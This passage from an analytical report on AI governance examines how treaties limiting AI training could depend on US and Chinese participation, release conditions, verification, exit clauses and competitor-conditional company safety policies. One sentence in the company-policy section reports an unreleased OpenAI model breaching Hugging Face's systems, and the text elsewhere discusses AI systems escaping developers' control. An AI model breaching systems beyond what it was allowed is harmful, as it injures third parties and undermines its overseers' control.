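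Rivals would still have to trust each other's institutes. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would need to accept its results. If an American institute decided that an American model was safe enough, China might reasonably wonder whether the institute would have judged a Chinese model the same way. Trust is even harder because tests can't yet certify that a model is safe.

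Another plan could start without either power. A coalition of middle powers would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and penalise anyone, including a superpower, who pursued dangerous AI research. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the economic test, but together they have fewer than 800 million people, about 9 per cent of the world's population. The coalition would probably need India, or several other large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India could then become the holdout, as it did with the nuclear test-ban treaty.

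The coalition would also face much richer opponents. Brookings, an American think tank, cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and doubts that any group of middle powers could match that. Forethought, a research group, recommends that middle powers bargain with the United States over the help it needs to beat China. That might win Britain better terms from Washington, but it would make a joint agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

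### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already signed one binding treaty on AI, a convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI. It does not limit training or cover national defence.

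The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to LexBlog, a legal news site. No particular country has to be among the five. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in its treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Because the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention needed at least four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

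The convention permits only one kind of reservation, which lets a federal state fit its duties to the division of power between its central government and its regions. The United States could use it, but not to make its duties depend on China. The European Union, Norway and Ukraine have attached declarations, mainly about how they will deal with private companies. Ukraine also declared that the convention won't apply in territory Russia occupies until Ukraine regains control there. This declaration comes closest to a condition about a rival, but it reflects what Ukraine can enforce, not a demand for reciprocity.

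Governments give up little by accepting this rule, because most of the duties are what Fitzmaurice called integral, meaning that they bind each state whether or not the others comply. If a faulty algorithm denies a British citizen a benefit, the harm is the same whatever China does. Yet the convention had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature, so fear of a rival is not the only reason governments ratify slowly.

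### Why a training limit might wait for both

A rival can overtake a country that observes a training limit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one enforced the pause elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

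In December 2026 the best models that anyone could download came from China and were still some months behind the leading American systems. The real gap may have been wider, because the leading laboratories had stronger models they hadn't released.

A simple model shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose the leading country is *g* months ahead and pauses alone for *P* months, while its rival keeps going at the same pace. The world's most advanced AI is then delayed by *g* or *P* months, whichever is smaller, and the leader finishes *g* − *P* months ahead. For a six-month American lead and a two-year pause, the results are:

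| Who pauses for 24 months | Delay to the most advanced AI | American position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 6 months ahead |
| United States alone | 6 months | 18 months behind |
| China alone | None | 30 months ahead |
| Both | Up to 24 months | 6 months ahead |

The strongest case for a joining condition is that a country pausing alone would do little or nothing to delay the most advanced AI. The United States would give up two years of progress to delay it by six months. China would give up just as much without delaying it, so it has even more reason to wait. A third country is in much the same position as China. If Britain alone limited training, the most advanced AI would arrive at about the same time, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could move its large training runs abroad.

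A partial pause would also slow down the most careful countries while reckless ones raced ahead, as MIRI points out in a reply to critics. Researchers might then move to the countries that had not joined, and firms there could undercut competitors that had to pay for safety measures. Most of these problems would be much smaller if both leading powers had to join before the limit began.

The model leaves out several things that could change the numbers. A Chinese company that learns from published American models might slow down once it had nobody ahead to copy. American companies could keep building data centres during a pause and regain some of their lead afterwards. On the other hand, stolen software or AI that speeds up research could help the rival catch up in less than six months.

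By the same arithmetic, a joining condition is unnecessary when a country's lead is longer than its planned pause. With a six-month lead, the United States could pause alone for three months, delay the most advanced AI by the full three months and still be ahead.

### What waiting for both would cost

If AI duties began only once both the United States and China had joined, either country could block them, and the wait could be long. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of joining in any given year, independently of the other. A treaty that needs only one of them would wait 2.8 years on average, and a treaty that needs both would wait 7.2 years. In practice, each country's decision would influence the other's, which might shorten the wait, but the US Senate took half a century to approve the Geneva Protocol.

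The limit would weaken while governments waited for the United States and China to join. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore produce a model as capable as one that needed nine times as much computing when governments signed the treaty. Developers would also have bought more chips, so inspectors would have more to find. Negotiators could make the limit fall automatically each year until the treaty took effect, but developers would then face a much stricter limit than the one first announced.

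Each power might also wait for the other to take the first step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares some AI proposals to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled atomic energy. The United States wanted inspections to be working before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A joint start would solve the legal part of this problem, since neither country would be bound before the other. But it wouldn't get either government to ratify first, and the one that did might look as if it had made a concession for nothing.

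If the whole treaty takes effect only once the United States and China join, a refusal by either one also holds up duties unrelated to their rivalry, much as France's objection to submarine rules held up the 1922 gas ban. For example, if China refused to join because it objected to inspectors, Britain and Japan might be unable to exchange reports of AI accidents under the treaty.

The condition may also leave out countries that matter. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players because they control crucial steps in making advanced chips. A treaty could start with the United States and China as parties while ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, still sold to outsiders. Negotiators could add the Netherlands to the list, but that would let it block the treaty from starting. They could hardly add Taiwan, because few governments recognise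 it as a state and China would object.

Supporters of a joining condition can fairly reply that a training limit isn't worth having until both powers join, but this reasoning doesn't hold for the other duties in these drafts.

### Duties worth performing alone

One way to sort the duties is by whether Britain would be glad to have performed each one even if neither the United States nor China ever joined.

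| Duty | Value to Britain if neither joins | What changes if both join |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals harm at home | Warnings also come from the main developers' countries |
| Outside testing | Works on any model a developer will share | Access no longer depends on goodwill |
| Protecting models from theft | High, especially while rivals remain outside | Still useful against criminals |
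| Checks on cloud customers | Finds large training runs at home, but customers can go abroad | Customers have fewer places to go |
| Chip register | Shows what hardware is in the country | Gives foreign inspectors a list to check |
| Training limit | Delays almost nothing and may drive developers away | Can delay the most advanced AI |

Scholefield and colleagues recommend adopting several of these duties without waiting for an agreement. They would require companies, and allow citizens, to report harm caused by AI, partly because the public may not support a strict treaty until it sees concrete harm. They would also have governments require audits of developers' security and management, and make cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

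Governments have already started testing AI models without a treaty. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The tests worked because the companies cooperated. If a company refused, Britain could make testing a condition of selling the model there, but it couldn't require tests of a model that an American or Chinese company used only internally.

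A chip register falls somewhere in between. Britain would learn nothing about hidden data centres in China from its own register, but having one would make a later limit much easier to start. Under the earlier draft on the book's website, countries had 120 days from entry into force to find every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it into a declared facility. That is very little time for a government that has never counted its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule covers many university clusters as well as giant data centres.

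If a state acts alone, companies still have to fill in the forms, and some may threaten to leave. But they are less likely to move a research team because they must report incidents than because their main product is banned.

### Four designs compared

Negotiators could handle American and Chinese membership in at least four ways. The table shows which duties Britain would have at each stage, assuming it has joined along with other middle powers.

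| Design | Neither power has joined | One has joined | Both have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must join | None | None | All duties |
| Either one suffices | None | All duties | All duties |
| Party-only duties | Owed to the other members | Also owed to that power | Owed to both |
| Duties that deepen | Reporting, testing and a chip register | Also notice of large training runs and shared inspections | Also a training limit |

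If both countries must join first, the treaty never requires Britain to hold back its own developers while the two leading powers race. But until they join, Britain gets nothing from the treaty, and it can't control when that happens. It could still pass its own laws on testing and reporting, but it couldn't rely on the treaty to make Japan or Canada do the same. Once the treaty took effect, its terms might mainly suit the United States and China, like the council in Scher and colleagues' draft.

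If either power's joining is enough to start the duties, neither can block the treaty alone, and it would probably start years earlier for Britain. But the training limit would then bind one power without the other. If the United States joins first, it and Britain hold back while China catches up, as in a lone American pause but with a few more countries. If China joins first, the most advanced AI isn't delayed, because American companies are building it. Each power would therefore rather let the other go first, and might not join at all unless it could make its own ratification conditional. The Arms Traffic Convention shows what can happen when several states do that.

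Duties owed only to other parties don't work for a training limit, just as they didn't for destroying gas stocks. They work better for things that a country can give to one state and withhold from another, such as test results, accident warnings, chips and market access. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scher and colleagues go further and would let only parties own or run the chips that could lead to superintelligence.

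The value of this design to Britain depends heavily on which power stays out. Britain could share test results with the United States and withhold them from China without much difficulty. But if the United States stayed out, the trade rules might require Britain to restrict the American AI services that its companies use every day. A middle-power coalition would face that problem from the start, so Britain might do better to limit the party-only rules to information at first.

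If the duties increased as the United States and China joined, Britain could start with measures it would want anyway. Whichever power joined first would take on moderate duties, such as giving notice of large training runs, but would not have to stop training while its rival continued. The training limit would begin for everyone when the second power joined. This would remove most of the danger of going first and give inspectors time to practise before the limit began.

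The design has some precedent. In the 1936 naval treaty, the limit on the size of battleship guns depended on whether Japan accepted it. Scher and colleagues also sketch a path that moves from declarations and information-sharing to tests of inspection methods and then to limits, with governments negotiating each new stage when they are ready. A treaty with deepening duties would settle the stages in advance, so China's ratification would change Britain's duties without further talks.

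That certainty could also put governments off. The United States might refuse even the early duties if they led automatically to a limit that it didn't want. Both powers might join late, or never, because they could benefit from British reporting and testing without joining. Britain would also have to decide at the start what it would accept years later, when the technology could be quite different. A short review before the training limit began would help with this, but letting any party use the review to stop the limit would restore the veto.

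### Where governments and AI companies stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. By the end of 2026, officials in both countries were saying more about the subject, but they were discussing different measures.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, 2026). In the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that rapid self-improvement by AI could threaten human survival. China can set domestic standards without waiting for the United States, but doing so falls far short of offering to stop large training runs.

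In the United States, much of the pressure came from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. It called for a deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so it depends on both countries agreeing and on each being able to check the other.

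Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

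Congress could pass such laws without a treaty, but the plan might not last unless Chinese companies also slowed down. If the American lead is about six months and they did not slow down, one 90-day wait could use up half of it and two could use it all. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape for their own benefit, according to the news report *AI leaders beg* (2026).

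On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

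The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block a joint text even though no treaty gives it a veto. Britain could require incident reports and independent checks at home without either country. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). Duties that Britain could usefully perform alone may therefore have to wait for other governments.

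## AI duties that lapse if the United States or China breaks them

Suppose the United States and China have both joined a treaty that limits AI training, and one of them, say China, breaks the limit. Under a release condition, the United States could lawfully exceed it too. The gas treaties relied on this kind of threat to discourage the first violation, but a training run, unlike a gas attack, can't be directed at one enemy alone. An American run would leave China's new system in place and add a second one. If either system escaped its developers' control, the harm could reach Britain, Brazil and the United States itself.

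An American run could still keep the United States from falling behind China in weapons or business, so resuming would reduce that danger but increase another. A threat is credible only if the government making it would want to carry it out when the time came, and that depends on which danger it thinks is larger.

### When the threat to resume is credible

In the earlier model of gas warfare, the payoff when both sides broke the rule (P) was higher than the payoff for complying while the enemy did not (S), so the victim of a gas attack preferred to reply in kind. With AI, P may be lower than S, in which case a state would do better to keep complying even after its rival breaks the rule.

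In an example with invented numbers, each country loses 1,000 points if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A country gains 20 points if it alone races and loses 20 if only its rival does. A worried government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one country races and 15 per cent if both do, because each would take fewer precautions in order to beat the other. An unworried government puts these chances at 0.5 and 1 per cent.

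| Outcome | Worried government | Unworried government |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | −100 + 20 = −80 | −5 + 20 = 15 |
| Neither races (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −150 | −10 |
| Only its rival races (S) | −100 − 20 = −120 | −5 − 20 = −25 |

If China breaks the limit, a worried American government gets −120 by continuing to comply and −150 by resuming, so its threat to resume is not credible. An unworried one gets −25 by complying and −10 by resuming, so its threat is credible. More generally, resuming is the better choice if

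m > (c₂ − c₁)L

m is the loss from being left behind, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and c₁ and c₂ are the chances of catastrophe when one country races and when two do. In this example, the wronged state should resume only if a second racer adds less than two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

The formula depends on the danger that a second run adds, not the total. If a government thought that China's run alone had a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that a second run would raise this to 91, it would add little to the danger by racing but could reduce it far more by stopping China's run.

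Two worried governments hardly need a release condition, because neither would want to race even if the other held back (−80 is worse than 0). Scher (2025) similarly argued in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owners along with everyone else. Two unworried governments are much like Britain and Germany with gas, and the threat of a matching violation could restrain both.

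The release condition is least useful when a worried government faces an unworried one. An unworried China would get 15 points by racing alone but lose 10 if the United States raced too, so it would hold back if it expected the United States to follow. A worried United States would rather not race even if China did, which makes the threat ineffective against the kind of rival most likely to cheat.

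China couldn't be certain of this. American companies and generals might push a reluctant president into resuming, and in this example a 60 per cent chance of that would be enough to cancel China's expected gain. Congress could also pass a law that made resumption automatic. But such a law would be a big risk for a worried government, because if China cheated anyway, the law would force the United States into the outcome it feared most.

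### What a hidden head start does to the threat

A secret training project could go on for months, whereas soldiers usually notice a gas attack within hours. The research organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If the doubling continued at that rate, task length would grow about tenfold during a violation hidden for twelve months (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The best public models at the time of the report could do tasks of up to 27 hours, so a tenfold rise would mean tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

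A secret project would probably progress more slowly than that. METR's trend comes from an open race in which several rich companies build enormous data centres and learn from each other's products. A team hiding from satellites would have fewer chips and people, but it might start with stolen software or use existing AI to speed up its research.

Even a credible threat can fail to deter cheating if detection takes too long. Suppose both governments are unworried, and each month of head start gives the country ahead one point and takes one from the other. China cheats for *h* months before the United States finds out and resumes at the same pace. China ends up with *h* − 10 points, which is better than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint if *h* is more than ten. After twelve hidden months, the United States would still rather resume (−22) than stay behind (−25), but China would have gained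 two points by cheating. If the violation stayed hidden for more than fifteen months, the United States would do better not to resume.

A country that resumes AI training late stays behind unless it can move faster than the violator, whereas an army that retaliated late in gas warfare still made its enemy face gas too. A clause that releases countries from an AI duty when a rival breaks it therefore needs much faster detection than a similar clause for gas, even though forbidden training is much easier to hide than a gas attack.

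### How inspectors might find a secret training run

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Scher points out that one H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 uses as much as a fair-sized town. Satellite images can also show the construction and the cooling equipment. New chips are fairly easy to track because, by Scher's rough estimate, only about three factories make the main component of the advanced ones. Small clusters of older chips are much harder to find, and inspectors would depend on police work and on owners obeying the law.

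A violator could also run forbidden training inside a declared data centre, where most of the chips are legally running existing models for customers. Scher and colleagues list several ways to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on other machines and see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, whereas a finished model can answer questions with little traffic between groups, so slow connections would block the training but still let existing models run. Slowing the connections would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow ones. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

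Research that makes training cheaper leaves even fewer traces, because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher calls the difficulty of verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

If evidence pointed to a particular building, a party could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. It could not move a data centre in that time, but it could easily stop a program and send the trained model elsewhere over a cable. Inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most twenty such inspections a year.

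The larger problem is who decides whether the United States or China has broken the treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, which at first has only those two members, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. The earlier If Anyone Builds It draft required only a majority vote of its larger council, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention an accused state cannot block an inspection alone. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by giving both powers all the monitoring data, so each can reach its own conclusion. But if only one of them accepts that a breach occurred, that is a poor basis for releasing every party from the treaty.

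### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that China is hiding a large training run. Suppose also that monitors would detect such a run 90 per cent of the time, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when China was honest. Over a thousand years, they would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32 per cent of the alarms would be correct. If China obeyed the treaty for ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65 per cent.

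A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. An alarm from both would then mean an 81 per cent chance of a real violation. But requiring both alarms would catch only 81 per cent of real violations, instead of 90.

Under a full release condition, a mistaken alarm, such as one caused by a misread electricity bill, could free every party from the limit. American companies would start large runs. China, having obeyed the limit, would see the United States break it and would then start runs of its own. Each country would then have good evidence that the other was racing. In the worried government's view, the mistake would have taken both countries from 0 to −150.

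Such a mistake would also be hard to undo. Two countries that had trained stronger models by mistake would still have them, as would anyone who had stolen a copy, whereas two armies that had started using gas by mistake could stop the next day. Britain and Japan would face the added risk too, despite having no part in the quarrel, so they have a strong reason to want a say in whether American suspicion is enough to release anyone from these duties.

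### Twelve months' notice or four

Scher and colleagues want to make leaving the treaty difficult because one country's exit could start a race that others would join. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice under the same "extraordinary events" formula that nuclear treaties use. During that year it would have to give up or permanently disable every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. It would also have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous systems.

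This clause cannot serve as a release condition. If the United States left because China was cheating, it would spend a year dismantling its own AI industry while China carried on. Few American presidents would use the clause, and some might refuse to join a treaty that contained it.

The draft deals with cheating mainly through what it calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, a party may sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should come after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must announce what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties agree not to treat the action as aggression.

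Unlike a training run, a protective action can be aimed at the violator. A worried government could also threaten one more credibly than it could threaten to race, because a successful action would reduce the danger of catastrophe, while racing would add to it. But bombing a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and on Iraq in 1998, but neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The attacker would also judge the evidence for itself, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

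The article is also legally weak because it covers states that have left the treaty or never joined, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they say may require pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent, and it would be hard to justify striking a training run that might lead to a dangerous system years later.

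Scher and colleagues also mention less violent methods that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches inside each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could also require regular approval from several countries to keep working. These methods could target a violator without killing anyone, but a hacker might trigger them, or a government might use them in an unrelated dispute over Taiwan.

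In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a notice period of four months. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training but cannot switch off each other's chips, and a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest completed data centre of the relevant kind took about four months to build, while the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. With four months' notice, the members could be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Finke notes that this period is at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau studied, so most of those treaties require a longer wait.

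Finke's agreement would also have a fixed term of five years, after which the parties would agree on conditions for raising the limit, extend the agreement for two years or end it. A government that wanted to leave might be willing to wait until the term expired, though developers who expected the limit to end could spend the last months preparing for a race.

The main argument for a short notice period is that a government that feels trapped may cheat instead of leaving. But Finke would include an exit clause only because a country outside the agreement might catch up and build frontier AI. Without that risk, Finke would leave the clause out, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from nuclear treaties. The naval treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, because it let any party end it on two years' notice, and Japan did so.

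A four-month notice period works better against an outsider building openly than against a member cheating in secret, because it adds to the cheat's head start. Suppose inspectors discover a Chinese run after six months. Under Finke's terms, China would be ten months ahead before the United States could lawfully resume, which is China's break-even point in the earlier example. With a twelve-month wait, China would be eighteen months ahead. The United States might instead be able to suspend the treaty for material breach, but general treaty law normally requires three months' notice for that too, unless the case is especially urgent.

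### Ways to release only part of the treaty

Negotiators could limit what a violation allows the other parties to do. In the table's hypothetical case, the training limit is 10²⁴ operations, and the United States accuses China of running three times that many.

| Design | If China did break the limit | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The United States may train without limit | The two countries may start a race by mistake |
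| Proportionate suspension | The United States may train up to 3 × 10²⁴ | One larger American run takes place |
| Release after a joint finding | The United States must wait for the finding | Nothing changes if inspectors clear China |
| Sanctions instead of matching | China loses access to chips and trade | China loses them until inspectors clear it |
| Core that never lapses | The training limit ends but inspections continue | Inspectors can still discover the mistake |

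Proportionate suspension would work like the naval escalator clause of 1936. It suits a numerical limit, and a small violation would no longer release every party from all its duties. But inspectors would have to know how large the violation was, and secret training runs are the hardest for them to measure. If the United States overestimated a Chinese violation and matched its estimate, China could claim a right to match the American run, and the limit would rise in steps. A worried government might not want to use even this limited right, because a run three times the limit would still add to the danger.

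Requiring a joint finding would give the treaty an independent fact-finder, which the Geneva reservations lacked. The procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues is fast enough to be useful. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the default procedure in treaty law can take 31 months. But the draft's council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

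Negotiators could exclude the accused country from the vote. If the council had only two members, the accuser would then decide alone, so negotiators would need to add other countries or a panel of technical experts. The United States and China might not let outsiders make such a judgment. A deadline would be a compromise. If the council reached no finding within 30 days, for instance, the accuser could take a limited step, such as a proportionate suspension. The accused would then gain less by blocking the finding.

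Sanctions have a big advantage over matching violations because they mainly hurt the violator. In the earlier example of a worried United States and an unworried China, China expects to gain 15 points by racing alone. If sanctions made it lose 20 points, it would end up with −5 and do better to comply. If the United States lost 5 points by imposing sanctions but would avoid a loss of 120 if China stopped at once, they would be worth trying even with a 5 per cent chance of success. The United States can therefore credibly threaten sanctions even though it can't credibly threaten to race.

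Sanctions might be too slow or too weak. Members could refuse to sell China advanced chips and chip-making machines, but China would keep the chips it already had and could make more itself. If the United States were the violator, Britain and Japan might be unwilling to cut trade with an ally they depend on. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows the council to require extra monitoring or make a violator give up some of its chips. These measures would address the danger more directly, but both would require the violator's cooperation.

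Another option is to exempt a core set of duties from lapsing. The core might include inspections, incident reports, a hotline and protection of models against theft. These duties stay useful during a race, and each would help the parties find out whether an accusation was true. Russia did the opposite in 2023, when it kept the New START limits but ended the inspections.

A permanent core could also make a threat to resume credible again. Suppose that safety tests and incident reports made an American run much safer, so that it raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 11 rather than to 15. In the worried government's calculation, P would rise from −150 to −110, which is better than the −120 from complying alone. Carrying out the threat would also do less harm. A violator might ignore the core too, but the other parties would still be following it.

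### Company policies that depend on competitors

AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies. These policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent.

Since April 2025, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for its most dangerous models, has provided that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the competitor's.

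These limits are more careful than those in the old gas reservations, and they look similar to the warning and proportionality rules in Britain's 1998 statement on reprisals. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The third limit is also weaker than it sounds, because once one unsafe system is on the market, a second may add little to the total risk, and a third or fourth company could make the same argument. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

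The clause may not last. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

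OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It announced the pause without waiting for a competitor to do the same. A company may therefore hold back alone for a while when the danger comes from its own models, though it gives up far less by pausing one run than it would under the open-ended limits in the draft treaties.

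The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is closer to a joining condition than a release condition, because the company's adoption was uncertain from the start.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 rewrite instead contains plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the industry that it will not promise to follow alone. The plans are roughly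 equivalent to core treaty duties that never lapse.

Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same argument is made against a lone American pause, and it has the same weakness here, since each company can use it to justify continuing.

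Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
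- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment is based on the fact that a developer well ahead of its competitors can pause without losing first place. The second takes effect once every relevant competitor is behaving safely. They leave a large gap, because neither requires Anthropic to delay if a competitor is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

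The change drew strong criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. Part of the dispute is about whether the old pledge was ever unconditional. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but many readers understood the pledge as firm. GovAI, an AI governance research group, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that its first reaction was rather negative, but also that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards and had added new reports on overall risk.

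A more practical problem is that Anthropic would need good evidence about competitors' unreleased models and private safety work to know when a commitment applied, and it acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough. Even its own position can be hard to judge. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

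Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second about a single model. But if a company with full access to its own data finds the threshold this hard to apply, it will have much more trouble applying it to a competitor.

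Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and its current policy promises to "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. Competitors cannot rely on either statement when deciding whether to hold back themselves.
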